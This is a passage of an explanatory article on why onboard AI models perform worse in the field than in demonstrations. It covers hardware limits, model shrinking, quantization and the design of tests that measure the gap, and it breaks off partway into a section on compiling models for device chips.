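# Why onboard AI performs worse in the field than in demonstrations, and how to test it before safety-relevant use

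## Onboard AI and the inference from demonstration to field

Onboard AI is artificial intelligence that runs on the device that uses its output, without help from a remote computer. A drone can use it to pick out vehicles in its own camera feed, and a phone can use it to recognize its owner's face and unlock. A phone app that sends a question to a data center and displays the reply is not using onboard AI. Engineers also speak of edge AI, often more loosely. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, includes nearby servers that a device can call on, which onboard AI in the strict sense excludes.

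The device handles inference, which means running a trained model on new data, such as a camera frame, to get an answer. Training, the slow process that sets the model's internal numbers (its parameters), normally happens beforehand in a data center.

### Why designers put AI on the device, and what limits it there

The most obvious reason to run AI onboard is delay. A car that sends its camera images to a distant data center has to wait for the reply, and the road changes while it waits. Connections also fail. Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, point to surgical robots, which can malfunction when a network drops out, and to battlefields, where an enemy can jam the link or destroy the hub that serves a group of devices. Radio traffic with a hub can also give away a soldier's position. Another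 reason is privacy. Apple encrypts the user data it sends to the cloud, so its engineers had to make face recognition run on the iPhone. For wildlife sensors in remote places, *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (2026) adds bandwidth and cost as reasons.

In exchange, the designer accepts a much weaker computer. According to figures that Miller and Lohn collected, Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, draws up to 350 watts and performs about 205 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The Jetson AGX Orin, also from 2022 and the most powerful Nvidia device module in their collection, draws 15 to 40 watts and performs under 7 trillion, roughly a thirtieth as many. A small drone cannot carry the H100 because it needs a bigger battery, and the board and cooling around a processor can multiply the processor's weight by ten.

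Memory is often just as tight. According to *Dora* (2025), a paper on spreading one model across several devices, a language model with 14 billion parameters needs more than 8 gigabytes of working memory even when each parameter is compressed to 4 bits. An iPhone 15 Plus has 6 gigabytes, which the model must share with everything else the device does. Environment and price can also limit the hardware. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, has a main computer that can't be replaced and is built on re-engineered processors from the 1990s, because the chips have to survive radiation. Hardening them raised their price to nearly $200,000.

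### How developers score a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known right answers and a rule for scoring. For a model that sorts pictures into categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of pictures it sorts correctly.

Object detectors need a more elaborate measure because they have to locate an unknown number of objects. A detector draws boxes on the picture and gives each one a category and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its category is right and it overlaps the true box closely enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the test pictures contain 10 trucks and the detector draws 8 truck boxes, 6 of them correct. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of real trucks it found, is 6/10, or 0.6. Lowering the confidence score required to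 report a box raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one category by averaging precision over the whole range of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all categories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In December 2022 the best detector on COCO, the most widely used detection benchmark, had an mAP of 0.654. Miller and Lohn shorten this to "65% precision", but it does not mean that 65 out of 100 boxes are correct. Neither mAP nor accuracy measures speed, so a detector that takes a minute per picture gets the same score as one that produces the same boxes in a hundredth of a second.

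### The CSET claim

Miller and Lohn first recommend accepting that many systems in actual use will do worse than those in "state-of-the-art or laboratory demonstrations". They write that this makes testing even more important at a time when, because of AI's successes, developers are under pressure to build it in quickly and leaders to field it quickly. They also recommend remembering that the same hardware limits apply to adversaries, some of whom may tolerate worse performance, and funding research on smaller models and better low-power chips.

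They based the claim on desk research and conducted no field trials. They gathered the published specifications of onboard computers in devices that work in the air, in space and on the road, then compared them with the requirements of the top models on popular benchmarks as of December 2022. Where the top model would not fit, they looked for a smaller one that would and noted its score. They also ran a large and a small version of one detector on a single news photograph, as an illustration, and compared Google's offline phone translations with its online ones. They acknowledge gaps in the data: many developers do not publish how much computing their models need, even fewer publish memory figures, and chip makers count operations in units that cannot be converted into each other.

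This method is well suited to showing that the best models do not fit on small devices, but much less suited to showing that a model that does fit will perform worse in the field than on the bench. For that, the report relies on other people's work, mainly an experiment in which object recognition models performed 40–45% worse on a new set of pictures meant to resemble real-world imagery. That drop is a good reason to worry, but the experiment only compared results on two sets of photographs.

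The worry extends beyond small devices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behavior in the real world. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) warn that benchmark scores can correlate poorly with performance in applications.

### The argument behind "it worked in the demonstration"

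People rarely write out the reasoning that takes them from a good demonstration to an expectation of good field performance. Written out for an onboard system, it needs at least these premises:

1. The model in the field is the model in the demonstration.
2. The device computes the same outputs from it as the demonstration computer did.
3. The sensors and the processor add no errors of their own.
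4. The answers arrive in time to be of use.
5. The conditions in the field resemble those of the test.

If all five hold, and the demonstration measured performance accurately, the system should perform about as well in the field as it did in the demonstration.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a school of thought in the theory of testing on which validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a test score, not of the score itself. On this view, whoever draws the conclusion has to state the conditions under which the score supports it. For example, mAP on COCO can be a good basis for choosing between two detectors but a poor basis for trusting either of them on a drone.

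Every premise is less likely to hold for onboard systems. The fielded model is often a smaller version of the well-known one because of the weight and power limits described above. Device makers then convert it for a different chip, often with lower-precision arithmetic, which can change its outputs. Cameras also differ. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites experiments in which lower-level differences between devices, including how they process raw sensor readings into a picture, changed a model's predictions. It concludes that a score measured off the device "is not a complete deployment guarantee". Conditions in use can also differ from those in training. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026) describes five training runs of a tiny vision model, each with about 30 pictures per category. In every run, the score on pictures taken under the training conditions overstated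 accuracy on the live camera, particularly for categories sensitive to slight changes in distance, angle or light.

Satisfying one premise can also mean violating another. If a designer fields the demonstrated model, it may run too slowly on the device's processor to answer in time. The standard fix is to use a smaller model, which satisfies premise 4 but violates premise 1.

If a premise of the inference is false, the demonstration no longer gives a reason to expect success in the field, but the system may still work. A smaller model may be good enough for the job, or errors may cancel out. Finding out requires testing the system, which first requires defining what to measure.

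### The gap

The gap is performance in the demonstration minus performance in use, on the same measure. If a detector has an mAP of 0.60 in the demonstration and 0.45 in use, the gap is 0.15, or 15 points, which is 25% of the demonstration score. Writers switch between points and percentages without saying so, so a "15-point drop" and a "25% drop" can describe the same result.

Comparing performance "on the same measure" requires using the same scoring rule. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, gave small language models multiple-choice questions about drone missions. The smallest model scored 13.50% when the scoring program searched its text for anything resembling an answer letter, and 5.05% when the program accepted only a bare letter. Someone who used the lenient rule in the demonstration and the strict one on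 the drone would report a gap of more than 8 percentage points, even with the same model and computer. "In use" also needs a precise definition. Binette and Reiter borrow a requirement from clinical trials, where investigators must define exactly what quantity they are estimating before they estimate it. For an onboard system, that means specifying the hardware and software, the operating conditions and the scoring rule.

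So defined, the gap has two parts that Miller and Lohn run together. Write R for the benchmark score of the reference model (the full-size one that recommended the technology), B for the benchmark score of the model that fits the device, and U for that model's performance in use. Then

R − U = (R − B) + (B − U).

The difference R − B is the performance lost by fitting the model to the device. A bench test can measure it, and often a published table is enough. In the CSET report's small-drone comparison, it is about 18 points of mAP. The difference B − U is what the fitted model loses between the bench and the field. No benchmark score measures this loss, however careful the laboratory work, and Miller and Lohn give no figure for it for the same drone. CSET's *Summary of ‘Onboard AI’* shifts the emphasis slightly by replacing "state-of-the-art or laboratory demonstrations" with "controlled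 demonstrations". That wording fits B − U better, while most of the report's evidence concerns R − B.

A buyer can avoid being surprised by R − B by asking the vendor for the score of the model that will ship, but asking for paperwork does not help with B − U.

### Staged demonstrations and luck

Staged demonstrations are a separate problem. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving through traffic and parking itself, and told viewers in an opening caption that the car was driving itself. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, later testified that the route was predetermined and that drivers had taken over during trial runs, according to CBS News' *Tesla engineer says company faked "full autopilot" video*, which cites Reuters. A test car hit a fence during attempts to film the parking. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged,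 Engineer Testifies* (2023), the car was not using technology that Tesla had deployed. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what could be built into the system.

The size of the gap can't be measured here because the video gives no demonstration score to compare with field performance. It shows one success out of an unstated number of attempts, by a system that customers could not buy. The remedy is to record every attempt, including failures.

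The other explanation to rule out is luck, since test scores vary from sample to sample. If a system's true success rate is p and it is tested in n independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95 tests in 100 land within two standard errors of p. For a true rate of 90% and 100 trials, that range is plus or minus 6 percentage points. A demonstration of 20 flights without a failure is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%.

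Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, show how to keep luck apart from the rest. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous picture-sorting benchmark, by following the original recipe as closely as they could, and split the difference between the old and new scores exactly:

old score − new score = (old score − true rate on the old kind of picture) + (true rate on the old kind − true rate on the new kind) + (true rate on the new kind − new score).

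The first term measures how much developers have inflated the old score by tuning their models to that test set. The second is a real difference between the pictures, and the third is sampling error. The models lost 11 to 14 points, although nobody had changed the models, chips or cameras. With 10,000 new pictures, sampling error could account for about 1 of those points. Recht and colleagues doubt that tuning explains the rest, since the ranking of the models hardly changed and the better models tended to lose less. They attribute the rest to slightly harder pictures.

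### When the gap is close to zero

Running a model onboard sometimes reduces its performance very little. Miller and Lohn found that Google's offline phone translations from French were somewhat further from a human translation than the online ones. The difference mattered little in practice, although one sentence came out misleading. They also describe a European satellite that sorted its pictures into cloudy and clear. Its engineers reduced the model's numerical precision with negligible effect, and it reached 96% accuracy, but the mission did not test it on snow or ice, which look much like cloud.

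The drone-question experiment is a more exact example, and it shows why a developer has to measure the gap rather than assume it in either direction. Michelson and colleagues ran the same model files on a Mac and on a Qualcomm development board of the type used in robots, with 2,000 questions for each. One model scored 41.10% on the Mac and 41.05% on the board. The other scored 69.30% and 68.30%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Moving to the board therefore barely changed the total scores.

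Yet the second model gave different answers on the board and the Mac for 224 of the 1,999 questions it processed, about one in nine. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these, only the board was right on 59, and both were wrong in different ways on the rest. When the team reran a sample of the disagreements, every one recurred, so these were stable differences between two computers running the same file. The board was also slower, taking about 6.3 seconds per question compared with half a second on the Mac. These tests were run on a bench, using questions rather than observations of the sky, so they don't measure how much performance is lost between bench and field.

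## Smaller models on small computers

The first premise of the inference is that the model in the field is the same as the model in the demonstration. A short calculation shows how power and weight limits can make this false.

### From watts to model size

A detector performs a roughly fixed number of calculations per picture, and a processor performs a roughly fixed number of calculations per joule of energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a device can process at most

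pictures per second = watts × calculations per joule ÷ calculations per picture.

The Jetson Orin Nano is an Nvidia computer module for drones and robots. It dates from 2022, but Le, Le and Vo (2026) still class it as modern in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*. In Miller and Lohn's hardware tables, it draws up to 15 watts and performs 2.56 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, or 0.17 trillion per joule. YOLOv7, a family of fast object detectors, also dates from 2022. Its largest member, YOLOv7-E6E, needs 843 billion calculations per picture, which would use about 5 joules on this module. At 15 watts, that allows three pictures a second. Real-time work takes about 30, which would require 148 watts at the same efficiency. The smallest member, YOLOv7-tiny, needs 13.8 billion calculations per picture and could reach 30 pictures a second on 2.4 watts.

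A computer that draws more power needs a heavier battery. If a battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the 148-watt computer needs about 250 grams of battery for a 20-minute flight, and the 2.4-watt one needs about 4 grams. The lightest drones in Miller and Lohn's comparison weigh 250 grams at takeoff, including the battery.

These numbers are rough. The same tables list Nvidia's V100, an older data-center chip, at 28 trillion calculations per second, but running YOLOv7-E6E on it at 36 pictures a second takes 30 trillion. The listed figure probably leaves out the chip's dedicated matrix units, and the Orin Nano's may too. Small models, though, tend to leave a chip partly idle. YOLOv7-E6E needs 61 times as many calculations per picture as YOLOv7-tiny, but YOLOv7-tiny runs only eight times as fast on the V100, at 286 pictures a second, which uses 14% of the listed capacity.

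Using 8-bit integers raises the Orin Nano's listed peak to 40 trillion operations per second, enough in theory for the largest model to process 47 pictures a second. Whether the drone can run the demonstrated model fast enough can therefore depend on how far the precision of the model's arithmetic is reduced, and reducing it can make the model less accurate.

These detectors fit easily in the Orin Nano's 8 gigabytes of memory. YOLOv7-E6E has 152 million parameters, which take up about 0.3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Language models are limited by memory speed, because the computer has to read nearly all their parameters from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produce. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes. The Orin Nano can read 68 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 19 tokens per second, however fast it calculates.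 An H100 in a data center reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so its limit is nearly 600 tokens per second.

### The CSET comparisons of 2022

Miller and Lohn's scores date from December 2022 and are now out of date, but they clearly show how much accuracy fell with each step down in model size. On COCO, YOLOv7-E6E had an mAP of 0.568, which detector papers usually multiply by 100 and report as 56.8. YOLOv7-tiny scored 38.7 with about 25 times fewer parameters and 60 times fewer calculations. The difference of 18.1 points is 32% of the larger model's score (Miller and Lohn write "about 35%").

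Accuracy falls more steeply towards the small end of the range. The standard YOLOv7, which is between the largest and smallest models in size, scored 51.4 with 105 billion calculations per picture. It uses 88% fewer calculations than the largest model and scores 5.4 points lower. The smallest model uses 87% fewer calculations than the standard one and scores 12.7 points lower. A device that can run the standard model therefore loses much less accuracy than one that can run only the smallest.

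Cars have far larger batteries than drones, but their computers can't draw on them freely. Regulations and industry standards require a car's computers, like its airbags and hazard lights, to run on a separate power source from the battery that drives the wheels. Tesla therefore designed its self-driving computer to use only 100 watts. It contains two identical chips, each able to run the AI alone, so that one can fail safely. In 2018 Tesla's head of AI said that bigger networks made all the predictions more accurate, but that the company's cars lacked the computing power to run them.

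Miller and Lohn judged that the Tesla chip could not run YOLOv7-E6E but could probably run YOLOv7-E6, which needs 39% fewer calculations and scored 56.0. This judgment is less reliable than it looks because it compares the 515 billion calculations YOLOv7-E6 needs for one picture with the 600 billion the chip performs in one second. At that rate, even the smaller model would process barely one picture a second, and a car has several cameras. With 8-bit integers, though, the chip's listed peak is about 74 trillion operations per second, which on paper is enough for either model. Miller and Lohn acknowledge that they could not tell whether the chip would be fast enough.

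Spacecraft that need radiation-hardened chips have even less computing power. The fastest such processor in the CSET tables, the RAD5545, performs about 3.7 billion calculations per second. Even YOLOv7-tiny would need nearly four seconds per picture on it, and the largest model would need nearly four minutes. Some drones have no more computing power than that. Captured Russian Orlan-10 drones contained a graphics accelerator designed in 2005, with a listed speed of 1.6 billion calculations per second, a figure Miller and Lohn could not confirm.

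### What current chips and detectors achieve

Low-power chips can now run much better detectors than YOLOv7-tiny. Le and colleagues collected benchmark results for the Hailo-8, a neural processing unit (NPU), which is a low-power chip built to run neural networks. According to its maker, the chip runs the smallest YOLOv8 detector (mAP 36.4) at 1,036 pictures a second, the second-largest (mAP 51.8) at 36, and the largest (mAP 52.9) at 18. A drone that could carry this chip and run the second-largest detector would score about 13 mAP points higher than the small drone in the CSET comparison and still work in real time.

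The maker, however, plugged the chip into a desktop computer. Another team mounted a Hailo-8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer that a small robot can carry. There the smallest YOLOv8 processed 13 pictures a second, roughly one-eightieth of the maker's figure, and its mAP was 32.0. Le and colleagues attribute slowdowns of this kind to the host computer, which has to prepare the pictures, pass them to the chip and remove duplicate boxes afterwards. The two teams' set-ups differed, so the 4.4-point drop in mAP may have nothing to do with the Pi. But a buyer who relies on the maker's speed when planning a small robot is likely to find the chip much slower in use.

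Detectors have improved too. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report scores from 40.9 for the smallest version of their new detector to 57.5 for the largest. Sapkota and Karkee (2025) give preliminary figures for its successor, YOLO27, in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review they updated in September 2026. The smallest version scores 42.3 with 3 million parameters, and the largest scores 60.4 with 72 million. Sapkota and Karkee advise waiting for independent tests. The published speeds also don't transfer to a drone, because the developers measured YOLO26 on a data-center chip and YOLO27 on a powerful workstation card.

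Size labels don't help much in comparing detectors from different families. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) warns that RF-DETR-Nano has far more parameters than the YOLO models called "nano", because the label only indicates a model's size relative to others in its own family.

Microcontrollers, the chips in battery-powered sensors, are at the bottom of the range. A typical one has 320 kilobytes of memory, compared with 4 gigabytes in an iPhone 11. MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, needs 1.7 megabytes of working memory even after compression to 8 bits. To fit detectors on such chips, developers have shrunk YOLO models to between 5% and 25% of their original depth and width. The fastest set-ups that Le and colleagues list take 0.1 to 1 second per image and score 7 to 17 for accuracy. The most accurate take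 1.3 to 12.8 seconds and score 35 to 41. These scores would be lower on COCO, because they come from an easier benchmark with a looser rule for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one.

### How engineers make a model smaller

The most common way to fit a model on a small computer is to choose or design a smaller architecture. Most image models consist of convolutions, layers that slide small grids of weights across the image and produce a stack of new images called channels. At each position, a layer with 3 × 3 grids, m input channels and n output channels takes 9 × m × n multiplications. MobileNet, a family of models from Google for phones, splits this work into two steps. The first applies one grid to each input channel to combine neighboring pixels, and the second mixes the channels. Together they take 9 × m + m × n multiplications, which is about one-eighth as many when there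 are 128 output channels.

Designers can also use fewer channels or smaller pictures. Halving the number of channels cuts the calculations to about a quarter. Halving the height and width of a picture saves three-quarters of the calculations, but distant objects then cover a quarter as many pixels. Designers can also remove components that don't help enough to justify the calculations they need. Jocher and colleagues removed a module that predicted the position of each box edge as a spread of probabilities. Removing it from the smallest version of YOLO11 cuts the calculations by 20%.

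Engineers prune a trained model by removing the parameters that appear to matter least, often those closest to zero, then training the rest a little longer to recover lost accuracy. Removing scattered single parameters makes the file smaller, but many chips still carry out the multiplications by zero. Engineers usually have to remove whole channels to make the model faster too.

Distillation trains a new small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The training label for a picture of a van contains only the word "van". The teacher's output might be 70% van, 25% truck and 5% bus, which tells the student which categories look alike. During training the student minimizes

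(1 − a) × (its distance from the label) + a × (its distance from the teacher's output),

where the engineer chooses a weight a between 0 and 1.

According to Le and colleagues, developers with a reasonably capable edge chip often skip pruning and distillation. They lower the precision of an existing small model instead, and keep the more elaborate methods for microcontrollers.

A smaller model can differ from the demonstrated one in design as well as accuracy, even when both have the same name. The two larger versions of YOLO27, for example, use a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the picture to each other, to produce a short list of objects directly. The two smaller versions use convolutions to propose many boxes across the picture. A demonstration of a large version is therefore little help in predicting which pictures a small one will get wrong.

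### What the average score hides

Developers who shrink a model usually report how far its average score fell. COCO, a benchmark for object detectors, has 80 categories, and mean average precision (mAP) weights them equally. If a detector's average precision for bicycles falls from 80 to zero and the other categories don't change, its mAP falls by one point. It could also lose that point by getting slightly worse in every category. Accuracy can fall even less when a model gets worse at a rare category, because it weights categories by how often they appear. If ambulances make up 1% of the test pictures and the small model misses half of those that the large one recognized, its accuracy falls by at most half a point, provided its other results don't change.

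There is reason to expect losses to concentrate in this way. Pruning removes the parameters that matter least on average, which can include those that help with only one picture in a thousand. In distillation, the student learns least about whatever appears least often in the training pictures. The size of the effect depends on the model, the task and how much the engineers removed, so a developer has to score each category before and after shrinking the model. Rare categories need extra test pictures, because ten pictures of ambulances are too few to tell a recall of 90% from one of 70%.

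Averages also mix easy and hard objects. Jocher and colleagues break down the scores of several earlier compact detectors by object size. The detectors score between 61.0 and 65.6 on large objects and between 25.7 and 29.8 on small ones. A detector with a respectable average can therefore be poor at detecting small objects, which are most of what a high-flying drone's camera captures. The scores don't show how much of the difference comes from shrinking the model, since large detectors also perform poorly on small objects.

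Part of the reason is how detectors are trained. A detector analyzes the picture at a grid of points, and a common training method uses only the points inside an object's box as positive examples. An object smaller than the grid spacing may contain no points, so the detector learns nothing from it, even though the object is correctly labeled in the training data. Jocher and colleagues fixed this in YOLO26 by enlarging very small boxes only when selecting the points.

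### When a small model loses little

The best case for small models is a CubeSat that the European Space Agency flew in 2020, which sorted its pictures into cloudy and clear with 96% accuracy. It was about the size of a briefcase, and a satellite of this type generates up to 60 watts for everything on board. Its engineers used a commercial vision chip, rounded the model's 32-bit numbers to 16 bits and gave the model only 30% of the camera's color bands. The satellite discarded pictures that were more than 70% cloud so it didn't waste its radio link on them.

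Miller and Lohn point out that the top image classifiers of 2022 would not have run on this satellite. Their example, CoAtNet-7, scored 90.9% on ImageNet, but its 2.4 billion parameters take up 4.9 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the chip has 4 gigabytes of memory. Memory is a firmer obstacle than speed. The model needs 2.6 trillion calculations per picture, which would take 2.6 seconds at the 1 trillion per second the chip's maker claimed, and a satellite might well accept that delay.

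A much smaller model, DaViT-B, would fit and scored 86.9%, compared with 90.9% for CoAtNet-7. According to the CSET report's tables, it has 28 times fewer parameters than CoAtNet-7 and needs 56 times fewer calculations. (The report's text says six and seven times, which matches a larger relative, DaViT-H, that scored 90.2%.) The four-point drop is much smaller than the 18-point drop from a similar reduction in YOLOv7, but DaViT-B still makes 44% more errors than CoAtNet-7 (13.1 per 100 pictures, compared with 9.1).

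Phone translation is the other case where a small model does well. Google's offline version came close to the online one, though Miller and Lohn show this with a single paragraph from a news story, which is thin evidence. Their explanation is more convincing. They cite research finding that, for a single pair of languages, large models are only slightly better than small ones, while translation is much better for languages with plenty of training text than for languages with little. They expect a small computer to reduce quality more when one model handles many languages.

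Both tasks are narrow, so the large model's extra capacity would have helped little. Detectors can also score much higher when they are trained for a narrow task. Miller and Lohn cite researchers who trained YOLO models to spot small drones and reached an mAP of nearly 96, about 30 points above the best COCO score at the time. So the accuracy a smaller model loses on COCO's 80 categories may overstate what it would lose on one job. Miller and Lohn expect large models to keep some of their lead after such training, but they did not measure how much.

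In both cases, errors also usually do little harm, because of how the output is used rather than how good the model is. If the satellite wrongly keeps a cloudy picture, it wastes some bandwidth. If it wrongly discards a clear one, the picture is lost, but one from a later pass will usually do. A tourist who gets an odd translation can ask again. In the war in Afghanistan, where coalition forces relied on interpreters, mistranslation caused real problems. Miller and Lohn recommend machine translation mainly for low-stakes uses or when no interpreter is available. A model accurate enough for a tourist could therefore be unacceptable for a soldier.

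### Whether small models catch up

Small models would still trail those used in demonstrations even if they reached the scores of earlier large models within months, because the demonstrations would by then use newer large models. If the best large model improves by r points a year and the small one reaches any given score k years later, the gap between them stays at about r × k points. It closes only if the delay gets shorter or the large models stop improving.

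Detectors allow a rough test, using the smallest and largest members of three YOLO families:

| Family | Smallest (mAP) | Largest (mAP) | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7, 2022 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 18.1 | Miller and Lohn |
| YOLO26, 2026 | 40.9 | 57.5 | 16.6 | Jocher and colleagues |
| YOLO27, 2026 (preliminary) | 42.3 | 60.4 | 18.1 | Sapkota and Karkee |

From YOLOv7 to YOLO27, the scores of the smallest and largest models both rose by 3.6 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. In both families, the largest model has about 24 times as many parameters as the smallest. The developers may have used different parts of COCO for these scores, so the exact match is partly luck, but nothing here suggests that the gap is closing.

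"Within months" is also too fast for detectors. According to Sapkota and Karkee, the smallest detectors from Ultralytics, the company behind most of these models, scored 37.3 in 2023 and 39.5 in 2024. They reached 42.3 in 2026, and at that pace they would need another nine or ten years to match the largest YOLOv7. Medium-sized models have improved faster. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of that detector, lists RF-DETR-L at 56.3 with 34 million parameters, close to YOLOv7-E6E's score from three and a half years earlier with 152 million. The objection may be stronger for language models, where people usually raise it, but the r × k argument applies to them too.

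Miller and Lohn expected the gap to close only if onboard chips improved while the demands of the best models leveled off. If chip performance and model demands both kept growing, they expected the gap to persist. That is roughly what has happened with detectors.

Progress in onboard AI still helps users whose task requires a fixed level of performance. If counting trucks at a depot takes an mAP of 50, no small drone in the CSET comparison could do it, but one with a current chip and a fast enough host computer probably can. For that user, it doesn't matter that the best detector now reaches 60. But a buyer who watches this year's demonstration still gets a different and weaker model than the one shown.

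The problem is worse when nobody can replace the hardware. Most satellites keep the chips they were launched with, sometimes for decades, so their operators can benefit from better small models only if those models run on the old chips. The International Space Station, where NASA has run picture sorters since 2021, is an exception because astronauts can swap its processors.

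## Reduced precision and conversion to the device's chip

The second premise of the inference is that the device's chip computes the same outputs as the computer in the demonstration. Two routine engineering steps can make this premise false. Developers usually store and compute the model's numbers with fewer bits, a step called quantization, and they use conversion software to translate the model into instructions for the chip.

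### Rounding a model to 8 bits

Models usually come out of training with their numbers in 32-bit floating point (FP32), a format with about seven significant digits. An 8-bit integer (INT8) has only 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. To turn a number x into an 8-bit integer q, the quantizer computes

q = clip(round(x / s) + z).

The scale s is the width of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents 0. Clipping replaces any value outside −128 to 127 with the nearer limit. The chip later approximates x as s × (q − z).

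The quantizer often sets s and z before the model goes into use. It can read the range of the parameters directly from the model, but the range of the activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next, depends on the input. So the developer runs sample inputs, called calibration data, through the model and records how large the activations get.

Suppose the activations in one layer range from −1 to 4.1 on the calibration pictures. Dividing that range into 255 steps gives a scale of 0.02, and a zero point of −78 makes −1 correspond to −128. An activation of 0.513 is 25.65 steps above zero, which rounds to 26. The chip stores 26 − 78 = −52 and reads it back as 0.52. If a single activation in one added calibration picture reaches 50, the scale rises to 0.2 and the zero point moves to −123.

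| Activation | Value read back without the outlier | Value read back with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 0.08 | 0.0 |
| 0.337 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 0.447 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| 0.513 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| 5.000 | 4.10 (clipped) | 5.0 |

One outlier activation in one picture has made every step ten times wider. The range that used to have all 256 values now has 26, so 0.337 and 0.447 are stored as the same value. Ignoring the outlier avoids this, but the chip then clips any large activation that occurs in use, as the last row shows.

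Wider integers don't always solve this. GENIE, Qualcomm's software for running language models on phones, can store activations as 16-bit integers, which can take 65,536 values. But *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that GENIE uses one scale and one offset for a whole block of activations. A block can contain 262,144 numbers. If outliers in the block reach −1,000 and 1,000 while nearly all the other activations lie between −1 and 1, those other activations share only about 65 of the 65,536 values.

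Calibration also makes accuracy depend on the sample pictures. *AIPC*, a technical report from Qualcomm (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says accuracy can fall severely if these pictures differ from those the device receives in use, or if the developer crops and scales them differently from the device's software.

### How much accuracy quantization costs

Convolutional image classifiers often lose little accuracy at reduced precision. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) reports measurements made at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute on phone, car and desktop processors. On a Qualcomm NPU, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 74.5% in floating point and 73.5% after Qualcomm's own tool quantized it.

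Shin's results for DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, were much worse. On 5,000 COCO images, 8-bit quantization cut its mAP by 43%, from 0.4207 to 0.2402. In a second test, on an Nvidia Jetson board, the loss was 44%. For small objects, the loss was 77–85%.

Engineers often respond to such a loss by leaving the most sensitive operations in floating point. Shin tried this with the 36 multiplications in which the transformer compares parts of the picture, and recovered less than 0.004 of mAP. Quantizing either half of the model alone caused most of the loss. The mAP fell to 0.2653 when only the convolutional half was quantized, and to 0.2391 when only the transformer half was. Both halves used a single scale for each block of activations, set by the most extreme values in 100 calibration pictures.

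Shin suspects that this way of setting the scale caused the loss, because a different toolchain avoided it. The compiler from DEEPX, an NPU maker, quantized the convolutional half and a small part of the transformer, and left the rest in FP32 on the host processor. DETR's mAP was 0.4377 before quantization and 0.4385 after. With the first toolchain, quantizing the convolutional half alone had caused a 37% loss. DEEPX's calibrator uses a running average, which reduces the influence of any single outlier. The explanation is plausible, but Shin reached it by elimination, and the two tests also differed in software, picture size and number of test pictures (5,000 and 500). A direct test would run both calibrators in the same toolchain.

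A known remedy, which evens out the activations before rounding, also worked much better in simulation than on the device. It recovered 60% of DETR's loss in Shin's PyTorch simulation of 8-bit arithmetic, but only about 9% on the device, where the software could apply it to only some layers.

Language models show a similar pattern. Cai and colleagues ran five of them, all with 4-bit parameters, on four phones and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the best result for each processor across several software frameworks.

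| Model | CPU | NPU | NPU with 16-bit integer activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26.75 | 26.79 | 37.89 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 20.15 | 20.15 | 23.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 18.11 | 18.17 | 22.96 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 13.59 | over 1,000 | 16.27 |
| Phi 3.5 mini, 3.8 billion | 11.42 | over 1,000 | 12.57 |

Moving a model to the NPU made almost no difference to perplexity as long as the activations stayed in floating point, except for the two entries over 1,000, which come from a software fault. Quantizing the activations raised perplexity by 10–42% compared with the CPU. Developers accept this increase because quantization more than doubles the speed.

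Rounding activations accounts for only part of that increase. GENIE, the framework that produced the 37.89 for the smaller Llama model, already had a perplexity of 31.4 on the NPU with floating-point activations, 17% above the best CPU result. Quantizing the activations raised perplexity by another 21%, but by only about 5% for the larger Llama model. In this mode the phone also stores its record of earlier tokens as 8-bit integers, so these figures combine the effects of both changes. The choice of software framework can matter as much as precision. MLLM, which also quantizes activations to 16 bits, had a perplexity of 46.4 with the smaller Llama model.

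Developers can't always choose the same precision on every device. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models that take both pictures and text, with precision settings that depended on the chip maker's framework. The tests used 4-bit parameters for the language part of each model on Qualcomm NPUs, and 8-bit integers for both parameters and activations on a Rockchip NPU. The language part of one model, Gemma4-E2B, took up 2.5 gigabytes in the Qualcomm format and 7.4 gigabytes in the Rockchip format. A test of Gemma4-E2B on the Rockchip board therefore uses different numerical values from a test on a Qualcomm phone.

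### From training framework to compiled file

Quantization is only one of the steps between a trained model and a working device. Su and colleagues describe the usual route for Qualcomm chips, and each step can change the model's outputs:

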